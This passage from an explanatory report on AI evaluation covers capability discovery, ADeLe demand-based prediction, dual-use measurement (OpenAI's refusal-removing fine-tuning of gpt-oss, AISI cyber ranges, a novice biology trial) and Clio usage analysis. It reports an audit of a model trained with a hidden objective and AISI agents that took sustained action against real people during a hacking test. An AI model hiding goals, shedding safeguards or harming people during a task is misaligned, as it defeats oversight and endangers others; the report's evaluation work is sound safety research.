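People still have to decide which discoveries matter. Lu and colleagues asked survey participants which results surprised them, and the participants picked about 37%, far too many to be useful. The models' choices were no better, so the researchers selected the published examples themselves. A developer should budget for several days of a specialist's time as well as a few hundred dollars of computing.

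Later tools have tackled some of these limits. ACE, a 2025 method that Afkanpour, Dige and colleagues developed at Canada's Vector Institute, searches one field at a time. A strong model divides a field such as mathematics into skills and writes tasks for each. The software then tests a model on some of the skills and estimates its performance on the rest. Working within one field let the researchers check for gaps by comparing their list of skills with the mathematical topics on Wikipedia, but nobody has a comparable list of everything a general model might do.

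Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, tests a model through a long conversation instead of single questions. A second model plays the users and simulates tools, and a third scores the transcript. Anthropic tried it on 14 models, using 111 starting instructions. Petri is designed mainly to find worrying behaviour such as deception, and would be of limited help to a developer looking for useful new applications. People also wrote the starting instructions, so each search still begins with something a person thought of.

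### Exploration by people who know the subject

Experts can notice things that a general model or an ordinary tester would miss, because they know what would be surprising in their field. Eliot Higgins of Bellingcat, for example, had spent years working out by hand where photos were taken, so he could compare the latest models' results with his own experience. Willison (2025) quotes him as saying that the models had "improved dramatically" since Bellingcat's tests in 2023. Higgins likened the change to replacing a hand whisk with an electric one, and was not worried about his job because someone still has to check the result.

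Burden and colleagues call a test interactive when a person guides it in real time and chooses each probe in light of earlier answers. This is an advantage over a fixed test, but it also makes it easy for testers to fool themselves. In *Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*, the programmer Simon Willison describes how o3 used details from his earlier ChatGPT conversations to guess where his own photos were taken. He had to switch off the memory features to prevent this. Location data stored in an image file can also reveal the answer.

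Testers also need to record failed attempts. People are more likely to share a photo that a model traced to the right street than one it placed on the wrong continent, so social media made o3 look more reliable than it was. Without a record of failures, readers can't tell whether three successes came from five attempts, which would be impressive, or from 300, which might be luck.

Software testers have a simple way to organize exploration, which Jonathan and James Bach called session-based testing in 2000. Each session has a charter (a sentence or two on what to explore), a time limit, and notes that somebody else can follow. The tester can pursue anything interesting within the charter.

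For example, the developer of the meeting assistant might give a speech therapist 90 minutes and this charter: "Find out what the transcripts reveal about a speaker apart from her words." She tries recordings of people with and without a stammer, and notices that the assistant's time stamps mark the blocked words quite accurately. She writes down the recordings, the settings, every attempt and what she thinks is happening. A colleague then tests the idea on 40 new recordings, with the speakers' names removed and a limit on errors set in advance.

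The therapist found a possible ability, and her colleague measured it. One person shouldn't do both with the same recordings, because the recordings that suggested an idea will nearly always seem to confirm it. The result might support a therapy product, but an employer could also use the same time stamps to identify staff who stammer.

The developer should invite people from several fields, including some with no obvious connection to the product. An interpreter, a union representative and a court reporter would each try different things with a meeting assistant. The EU's Code of Practice doesn't require developers to search for useful abilities or everyday misuse, so any such search is voluntary.

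### Predicting performance from a task's demands

Nobody can explore every new task by hand, so it would help to know in advance which ones a model is likely to manage. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for predicting this, called ADeLe, which rates tasks by their demands and models by the level of demand they can meet. Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research* page dates the *Nature* version of the paper to April 2026.

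It uses 18 scales. Eleven cover mental abilities such as attention, verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a task is and how long it would take a competent person, since both can make a task harder without requiring more skill.

Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5 or above", and a written guide describes every level with examples. Suppose Sally puts a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. A question about where Sally will look for the marble might rate 4 for understanding other minds but 0 for working with numbers. A separate measure records the chance that a random guess is wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

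Zhou and colleagues took 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks, covering 63 tasks, and had GPT-4o rate each on all 18 scales. To check the ratings, five people rated a sample of the questions and then agreed on one set of ratings. GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with theirs, where 1 means both rank the questions identically.

The ratings also show that some benchmarks do not measure what they are meant to. One, based on civil service exams, is supposed to test logical reasoning, but its questions also make considerable demands on most of the other scales, so an evaluator cannot tell from a low score which ability the model lacks.

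To measure an ability, the researchers give a model the questions and look at one scale at a time. At each level of that scale, they keep only questions on which no other demand is higher, so that the ability they are studying matters most. They then fit an S-shaped curve to the share of correct answers at each level. In its simplest form, the curve is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*a* − *d*))),

where *P* is the chance of success, *d* is the demand, *a* is the model's ability and *k* says how sharply success falls as demand rises. When demand equals ability, *P* is 50%. An ability of 4 therefore means that the model gets about half of the level 4 questions right, and not that it can do everything up to level 4.

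For example, Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. It correctly answered 62% of the questions used for that curve. If the test contained 500 copies of each of its hardest questions, the average would fall below 40%, but the ability would stay at 4.3 because the share of correct answers at each level would not change. Unlike an average score, the ability does not depend on the mix of easy and hard questions.

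The number does not depend on other models either. The ADeLe Team contrast this with methods that infer abilities from patterns across many models. One such study found three underlying abilities in language models and another found only one, and adding new models to the analysis can change these results.

### How good the predictions are

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each of 15 models to estimate the chance that the model will answer a new question correctly, based on the question's 18 demand ratings and its guessing score. They compared these programs with two other predictors that work directly from the question's wording. One is a Llama model with extra training for this purpose, and the other uses numerical summaries of the words.

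They scored the predictions with a measure called AUROC. This is the probability that the program predicted a higher chance of success for a random question the model got right than for a random question it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The averages in the table give more weight to the more accurate models.

| What the program had not seen in training | Demand ratings | Retrained Llama model | Word summaries |
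|---|---|---|---|
| The particular questions | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| The whole task | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| The whole benchmark | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

On familiar kinds of question, the demand ratings predict no better than the retrained Llama model. But once somebody has rated the questions, training takes only four seconds per model on a laptop chip, against 300 hours on a specialised processor for Llama. The demand ratings predict better when the task or benchmark is new, as it is for someone considering an off-purpose use. Their predicted chances of success differed from actual success rates by an average of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks.

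An AUROC of 0.75 is useful for choosing what to test first, but not high enough to replace testing. The predictions were also worse for models that reason at length, which are most like the models people use now. For OpenAI's o1, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute this mainly to gaps in their question set, including a shortage of very hard questions.

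Microsoft's *ADeLe* summary reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. In the 2025 preprint, 0.88 is GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar tasks. AUROC isn't the share of correct predictions, so an evaluator should check the exact result in the *Nature* paper before repeating the 88% figure.

### A worked prediction

Suppose a company wants the meeting assistant's language model to read the transcript of a disciplinary hearing and explain what each manager believed when the employee was suspended. The company rates the task with ADeLe's guide and looks up the model's abilities. All the numbers are invented, and the task makes no significant demands on the other scales.

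| Illustration: scale | Task's demand | Model's ability | Ability minus demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 3 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| Verbal comprehension | 3 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Understanding other minds | 4 | 3.4 | −0.6 |
| Applied knowledge, including law | 2 | 4.3 | 2.3 |

A simple approach is to assume that the scale with the smallest margin decides the result. That is understanding other minds, at −0.6. With *k* = 2, the chance of success is

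*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−2 × −0.6)) = 1 / (1 + e^1.2) ≈ 23%.

The company can also use the prediction to decide what to change. If it asks only for a list of who said what, the demand for understanding other minds might fall from 4 to 2. Attention then has the smallest margin, at 0.8, and the predicted chance of success rises to 1 / (1 + e^(−1.6)), or about 83%. Better legal knowledge would not change the predicted chance of success for either version of the task.

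If the model instead had to meet each demand separately, the company would multiply the four chances and get 18% for the original task and 73% for the easier one. Zhou and colleagues' program learns from results how the demands combine, rather than using a fixed rule. Under either rule, the company would do well to drop the original task or keep it for a person, and to test the easier one on real transcripts, since even an 83% chance of success means that about one list in six is wrong.

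The company should also be cautious about the score that matters most for the original task, because Zhou and colleagues had only about 300 suitable questions on understanding other minds and warn readers to interpret those results carefully. Existing benchmarks may provide the least evidence about the abilities an unusual use depends on most.

Hard questions are scarce too. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) applies a related set of scales to 19,535 questions, none of which reaches level 5 on any scale. Every question requires language, but 97% require it only at level 1 or 2. If a strong model answers nearly all of these questions correctly, the results show that its ability is high but not how high. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that developers have released much more powerful models since the first version of its method, and is asking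 other researchers to help extend the method.

The first version of ADeLe covers only text, so it could not have predicted that o3 would locate photos. Researchers can add scales for images or sound, but somebody must first think of the ability and describe its levels. None of the existing 18 scales, alone or combined, would reveal whether a model can detect illness in a voice. ADeLe is therefore most useful once a person or a proposer has suggested a new task. It also predicts only whether a model can do the task, and a model might understand the hearing but still refuse to discuss it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, a February 2026 paper, draws on the same scales to study propensities, meaning what a model tends to do.

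### When a search finds nothing

Suppose a tester asks a model where 100 photos were taken and it gets every one wrong. If its true success rate were *p*, the chance of 100 failures would be (1 − *p*)^100. That falls below 5% once *p* is more than about 3%, so the tester can be fairly confident that the true rate is no higher than 3%. But at a 3% rate, users who made 10,000 attempts a year would succeed about 300 times, and one success may be enough for a deliberate misuse.

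The calculation also applies only to attempts like the tester's, with the same kinds of photos, prompts and tools. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the work of bringing out a model's best performance. Without enough of it, a search can miss an ability completely, no matter how many attempts it includes.

To decide how much an empty search should reassure them, evaluators need to estimate how likely it was to succeed. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that the model has a certain ability, and that their search would find it 60% of the time if it were there. After finding nothing, the chance that the model has it is

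(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7) ≈ 15%.

Suppose evaluators think there is a 30% chance that a model has an ability, and their search doesn't find it. If the search would find the ability only 10% of the time when the model has it, the chance falls to 28%, and the evaluators have learned almost nothing. The number of hours they spent doesn't show how likely the search was to find the ability.

Developers can test how well their searches work by planting an ability for testers to find. For example, the developer of a meeting assistant could secretly train a copy to recognise a speaker's home region from her accent, then give testers both the copy and the ordinary version. If only two of six teams notice the ability, the developer knows that its searches often miss things. A planted ability may be easier or harder to find than a natural one, so planting several different ones would give a better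 estimate.

Anthropic has run a similar test with a hidden goal instead of a hidden ability. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a secret objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and training data as well as send it requests, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only send requests, and it failed. Four teams are too few for a reliable success rate, but the result suggests that an outside evaluator who can only send requests and finds nothing has weaker evidence that nothing is hidden than one with full access.

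A finding of no unexpected abilities can also go out of date when somebody connects a new tool or trains the model further. The report should therefore state which version the testers examined, who they were, what access and tools they had, how many planted abilities they found, and when somebody will search again.

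## Measuring dual-use capabilities

A search for unknown abilities may find one that could help someone do serious harm. The evaluator then has to measure how good the system is at the harmful task and how much it adds to what an attacker could do without it. Developers of the most capable models measure some of these abilities even if no search has found them, because the EU's Code of Practice and the companies' own policies already list dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

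### Why useful and harmful abilities overlap

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, had built software that proposed molecules for new drugs and predicted their toxicity, so that chemists could avoid the poisonous ones. For a conference on new weapons risks, Fabio Urbina and colleagues set the software to favour toxicity instead, an experiment they described in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022). In less than six hours, it proposed about 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons.

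The team made none of the molecules, and producing a weapon takes much more than proposing a molecule. But the company couldn't have removed the harmful ability and kept the useful one, since both depend on predicting toxicity. The researchers also admitted that they had worked in the field for years without thinking much about misuse.

The overlap is just as close in computer security, because a defender has to find a flaw before repairing it. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and kept from general release, was very good at finding and exploiting flaws. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, Anthropic said it had not explicitly trained the model to do this. The company attributed the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision.

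That is a company's account of its own product, and "explicitly" doesn't rule out training on closely related tasks. But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, a government body separate from Singapore's) similarly sees hacking ability as increasingly a by-product of general progress, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If that is right, a developer can't assume that its model lacks a dangerous skill just because nobody trained the model for it.

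### From a threat to a test

Measurement begins with a threat model, a statement of who might cause what harm and with what resources. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) examined how dangerous a malicious user could make OpenAI's gpt-oss models. These models are open-weight, so anyone can download and alter their weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The researchers assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could train gpt-oss further but couldn't build a similar model from scratch.

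In biology, however, they worried about a novice who might create a known biological threat with the model's help. The skilled person could publish an altered model, which the novice could then download. People have already published "uncensored" versions of other open models.

The evaluator then breaks the harm into steps and looks for those where a model could help. For example, one of OpenAI's biology tests covers five stages, from the first idea to the release of the biological agent. The steps that currently stop people matter most, because help with an easy step adds little risk.

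The same method works for an ordinary product. Suppose an employer must complete three steps to identify a union organiser from secret recordings. The invented figures show the chance of success at each step for an employer who has completed the earlier ones.

| Illustration: step | By ear, with a notebook | With free transcription software | With the meeting assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record staff without their noticing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
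| Put the right names to the voices | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| Find the relevant remarks in 300 hours of talk | 20% | 70% | 80% |
| All three | 4% | 21% | 36% |

The last row is the product of the other three. Once the employer has the assistant, recording people unnoticed is the hardest step, so the developer should also test whether anyone can switch off the recording notice.

Testing this should not expose a real organiser, so the developer can pay actors to hold staged meetings at which one of them is quietly planning a staff picnic, then ask testers to identify the planner. The task requires the same skills and hurts nobody. Biologists also use stand-ins, such as questions about laboratory problems that leave out hazardous material, or practical work with a virus that isn't known to cause disease.

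A stand-in can be easier or harder than the real task. If the actors speak more clearly than people whispering in a canteen, the test would overstate the danger. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that most of their tests are harmless substitutes for a few important steps, and so provide little evidence about whether someone could complete all the steps in sequence.

### Bringing out the model's best

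Evaluators who do too little elicitation can miss an ability or underestimate a known one. To elicit more, they can try better prompts, extra tools, more attempts, more computing time or further training.

Refusals are the clearest example of how a test score can badly understate a model's knowledge. On a set of long questions about biological threats, the released version of gpt-oss scored about zero because it refused to answer, while human experts scored roughly 20%. Wallace and colleagues then trained a copy to comply and to do better at biology, and that copy beat the experts.

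Token limits can also hide ability (a token is a word or part of one). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports results from tests that stopped each model after 2.5 million tokens. AISI kept the limit to compare new models with old ones, and says that the limit understates what models can do. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the limit, and also solved the sixth every time without it.

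Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success. A model that succeeds one time in ten will succeed at least once in 20 independent attempts about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9^20). Whether that matters depends on the threat model. Someone looking for flaws in published software at home can try hundreds of times, but an intruder in a company's network risks discovery with each failure. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. They thought that many attempts might be practical for the first attacker but would probably deter the second.

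More effort doesn't always produce a better score. In the same study, having the model choose among several possible next moves, or training it on a stronger model's successful solutions, raised hacking scores by no more than four percentage points. A report should list such failures along with the methods that worked, so readers can see how hard the evaluators tried.

Elicitation can itself also be dangerous. AISI gave some AI agents internet access during a hacking test because a real attacker would have it, and in a few runs the agents took sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened control of internet access and introduced live monitoring, then resumed most of its evaluations. Such precautions are clearly right, but they can make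 a test less like a real attack, and a model without internet access may score below its best. Evaluators should disclose the restriction and treat the score as a minimum estimate of the model's capability.

### Comparing the model with what attackers already have

Uplift is how much better people do with an AI system than with the other means they have. The employer looking for a union organiser has a 36% chance of success with the meeting assistant, 21% with free transcription software and 4% when listening by ear. The assistant therefore raises the chance of success ninefold compared with listening by ear, but only 1.7 times compared with the software. The second comparison is more useful in deciding whether to sell the assistant, because the employer can already get the free software.

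*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, applies this idea to open-weight models under the name of marginal risk. It means the extent to which such models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond that from closed models or older technology such as web search. NIST's draft guidance on misuse takes the same approach. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting convened by Columbia University, lists the framework's six steps:

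1. Specify the threat.
2. Work out how much risk there is without open models.
3. Work out which defences exist already.
4. Present evidence of the marginal risk.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against that extra risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The third and fifth steps are easy to forget because they concern email filters, laboratories and police forces more than models, as in Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example.

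In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the evidence of marginal risk to be weak for several kinds of misuse. They gave automated searches for software flaws as an example of low marginal risk, because defenders had long used automated tools too. They also said that the risk would change as models and defences changed. Models have since improved so much at hacking that the example needs to be checked again before anyone relies on it.

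A more basic objection is that small increases compound. If each of ten successive models raises a risk by 10% over the last, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, yet the risk ends up about 2.6 times as high as it was (1.1^10). Wallace and colleagues warn of this, although they rely on marginal risk in their own study. They recommend also considering absolute risk, so that a series of releases doesn't reach a dangerous level without any single large step.

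Absolute risk also has a drawback, because withholding a tenth model does not reduce the risk from nine that are already available. Evaluators can use marginal risk to judge what one release would change, and absolute risk to judge whether better defences are needed regardless of what any one developer does. To report both, they can measure marginal risk by comparing each new model with the best alternative available today, and absolute risk by comparing it with the tools people had in a fixed year.

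The developer should set a threshold for the result before seeing any scores. Otherwise, a developer that wants to sell the meeting assistant can see the 1.7 and then decide that anything below 2 is acceptable. OpenAI classes a model as "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. "Meaningful" leaves a lot to judgement, so OpenAI also compares test scores with those of experts. On one test of laboratory troubleshooting, the mark to reach was the 80th percentile of 12 experts' scores. That is a definite number, but with so few experts, it depends on how two or three of them did that day.

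### OpenAI attacks its own open models

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights to itself, so it can watch for misuse, improve its safeguards, ban users or withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer gives up these options permanently when it releases the weights. Anyone can remove the safeguards, and copies run on private machines where nobody can monitor them. A test of the model as released is therefore weak evidence of what people will be able to do with it.

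Before releasing its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to measure how much harm the larger one could be trained to do. Wallace and colleagues first rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without making it less capable. They then trained it for harmful uses in biology, with a web browser and specialist questions, and for hacking, with a computer terminal and 264 puzzles from security competitions. They used the training methods OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models, which few attackers could match.

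The altered model's biology scores rose a lot, partly because it had stopped refusing. It still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. OpenAI had rated o3, its closed model, below "High". The non-profit SecureBio helped run four more sets of questions, on which the altered model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 (a leading open model) with a browser.

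The training hardly improved the model's hacking. In five simulated networks, every model failed every time unless it received hints. Most of the failures had little to do with security. The model gave up too soon, misjudged time limits or used its tools badly. Developers work hard to remove these general weaknesses for ordinary customers, so the finding could not stay reassuring for long. It also fits AISI's view that hacking ability comes with general progress.

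The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the larger model did not reach "High" in either field, even after this training. OpenAI released the models. Another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss on most of the biology tests.

This was a much better test than counting refusals, which had been common practice for open models. The researchers did take a shortcut by not giving the competing open models the same extra training, which probably made OpenAI's gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was.

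How far the model was from the threshold is less clear. Its closeness to o3 is reassuring only if o3 was well below "High", and by then OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology. OpenAI was also judging a model it wanted to release. Wallace and colleagues add that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and that further training on the biological texts left out of the model's original data might have improved it more.

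"Worst case" in the study's title therefore means the worst that one skilled team could achieve in 2025. People can keep improving a downloaded model for as long as copies exist, using methods nobody had thought of when OpenAI tested it, but an attacker in 2027 will probably choose a newer model. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, was as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Each old model soon matters less while the best open model keeps improving, so marginal risk can fall even as absolute risk rises.

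### Questions about virology

The easiest way to gather evidence is to ask a model questions. The Virology Capabilities Test, introduced in 2025, covers laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong, but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions. The skill is dual-use because vaccine developers and people who intend harm both need to know why a virus won't grow.

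*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists 279 questions in the full test, 172 of which include images. Experts answered 21.1% of the 107 text-only questions correctly. This low score matters when interpreting a model's result, because a model that got 40% right would do almost twice as well as the experts and still get most questions wrong. The report also includes a warning that a result on the text questions doesn't represent the whole test. This is sensible because much laboratory work involves looking at things.

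Tests like this one are quick to repeat on each new model, so they make a good early warning. They are much weaker evidence about what a novice could do. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, point out that experts phrase the questions in technical language. A novice may not know what to ask, or notice that an answer is wrong. A correct written answer also doesn't show that the reader can carry it out by hand.

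### Attacks on a simulated network

Evaluators can test hacking more realistically, because attacks on networks take place inside computers. A cyber range is a simulated network that a model can attack safely. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 machines. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

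AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, finishing it in three of ten attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The following month, AISI reported on a newer version of Mythos Preview and on GPT-5.5. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported results from a harder range. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* is the source for the number of attempts on that range.

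| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
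| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The rise from three successes to six is weak evidence that the newer version of Mythos Preview is better. If the two versions were equally good, a difference at least that large would occur by chance more than a third of the time. Better evidence of improvement is that the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment, which the earlier version had failed to finish.

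Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the abilities of its model Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports one of their arguments, that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking tests. AISI's figures are consistent with that and show that Mythos Preview wasn't unique, but they don't show that it was weak.

A stronger reason for caution was that the first ranges were easy targets. The attacker started inside the network, nobody was defending it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access to them.

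Zero Energy addresses part of this objection because it has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, so the models had to find their own. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first try. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the cost of a typical run at $168.

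The new range still had no security staff to respond, and AISI had turned off one of Windows's protections for technical reasons. A configuration error also let the models reach protected internal systems without breaking in from outside first, though they had no login details. Real companies have older equipment, real users and cloud services, which may make an attack easier or harder. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks unaided.

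AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. This omission matters less when a model can carry out a whole attack by itself, because even a novice might need only to start it and point it at a target. AISI tested the models with their safeguards switched off, so the novice would also need a version without them. The results therefore overstate what an ordinary user could do with the public versions of Astra. They would more accurately indicate what a user could do with an open-weight model of the same ability, and the National Cyber Security Centre expects such models during 2027.

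A failure on a cyber range is harder to interpret than a success. AISI notes that a model may get stuck because it can't overcome a particular defence, or because it can't keep to a plan for hours. A small improvement in the model's general abilities could fix the second problem and reveal hacking skill it already had.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Making a biological weapon requires practical work, so the most direct evidence about uplift comes from watching people in a laboratory. From June to August 2025, Hong and colleagues ran what they describe as the largest trial of this kind, with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Each participant could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions and received instruction only in safety and in using language models.

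The participants worked on five harmless tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure, registered in advance, was how many people completed the three core tasks. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters turned off.

Four people in the language-model group completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, where 1 would mean no uplift. With only nine successes, chance could easily explain the difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with the models making success anywhere from much less likely to more than twice as likely.

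The researchers had expected many more people to succeed, about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the success rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success, an effect many people would find alarming.

Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between participants. They estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Given the statistical model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that range. Because the range includes both 1 and 2, the trial doesn't show uplift or rule out a doubling. A tenfold increase on a typical task is very unlikely for these participants and these language models.

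The case for some uplift is a little stronger than the main result suggests. People with language models were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked, and more of them succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), although that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. But the researchers chose the combined analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned test.

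The participants may also have got less help from the models than others would. About 40% of those with access never uploaded an image, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may have lacked the knowledge to ask good questions or spot bad answers. A trained biologist could gain much more, and a trial of novices does not measure that threat.

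The trial is also an imperfect guide to real attacks because its conditions were easier in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and, unlike a real attacker, did not have to obtain materials or connect the tasks into one project. But a real attacker could work for longer than eight weeks and ask other people for help.

The date of the study matters most, because participants used models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, with GPT-5 available only for the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues advise against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do. Someone who cites 5.2% against 6.6% to defend releasing a model in late 2026 is relying on weak evidence about much older models.

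Repeating the trial with current models would tell us more, but it would need more participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, at the usual 5% level of significance, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Recording how far each person gets, as they did, provides more information from a smaller group, but someone who fails at the last stage has still not made a virus.

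## Finding unintended uses in records of real use

Tests before release can show what people might do with a system, but a developer has to look at records from after release, such as conversations, complaints and crash reports, to learn what they actually do. These records can reveal uses that nobody thought to list beforehand, but they also miss a lot.

### From conversations to clusters

Users send Anthropic's chatbot Claude millions of messages a day, far more than anyone could read, and many of them are private. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes software that Anthropic built so that language models could do most of the reading. Analysts don't have to specify in advance what they are looking for, so the software suits a search for unintended uses.

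Clio first extracts attributes, called "facets", from each conversation in a sample, such as the language, the number of turns or what the user wanted. Ordinary code can count the turns, while a small language model writes a one-sentence summary of the request.

Next, Clio groups the summaries by meaning. An embedding model turns each summary into a long list of numbers, giving similar lists to summaries with similar meanings. The k-means algorithm then sorts the summaries into *k* groups. It starts with *k* central points, assigns each summary to the nearest point, moves each point to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The analyst chooses *k*, which can be many thousands.

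A larger model then reads some summaries from each cluster and writes a title and a short description for it. Clio also gathers the clusters into broader groups, so an analyst can start at "writing assistance" and narrow down to requests for help with a dark comedy.

Clio removes identifying details at four points. The first model is told to leave private information out of its summaries, and Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts. The model that describes the clusters is also told to omit private information, and a final model deletes any description that still contains some. Anthropic counts details as private if they could identify one person or a 15-person business.

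If the developer of the meeting assistant ran similar software, it might find a cluster called "summarise consultations between doctors and patients". The developer would learn that people were using the assistant in clinics, but not which clinics.

### How well Clio works

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations covering 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set, about subjects such as making illegal drugs, it was right 84% of the time. The researchers attribute the lower accuracy partly to the quality of these conversations, which Claude was reluctant to write.

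Both tests were easier than finding an unknown use because the researchers gave Clio the correct topics, and it only had to match its clusters to them. The first set also averaged nearly a thousand conversations per topic. When Clio had to create the broad headings itself, most made sense. But it put many questions about geopolitics under a heading that also covered troubleshooting technology, where an analyst could easily overlook them.

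People also checked 200 summaries of real conversations and judged 96% of them accurate. The main problem was that summaries of long conversations on several subjects sometimes left out requests, usually keeping the more harmful ones. That helps in a search for misuse, but it could hide a promising new use that someone mentioned in passing.

In a privacy test on a sample of 5,000 conversations, an AI model found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. The model had correctly classified 98% of a deliberately difficult test set. But in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio and found that layered protections like these can fail against a determined attacker.

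Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights, and in August 2026 presented a pilot that lets outside researchers run studies on Claude data. The company reported that an independent audit had failed to identify any users, although Annamalai and colleagues think the attacker in the audit was too weak. Another system, Urania, offers a formal privacy guarantee instead. Such guarantees usually limit how much any one person's data can affect the results, which also makes it harder to find a use that only a few people have discovered.

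Clio's published figures exclude Anthropic's business customers, so they provide little evidence of how people use Claude inside companies.

### What the usage studies found

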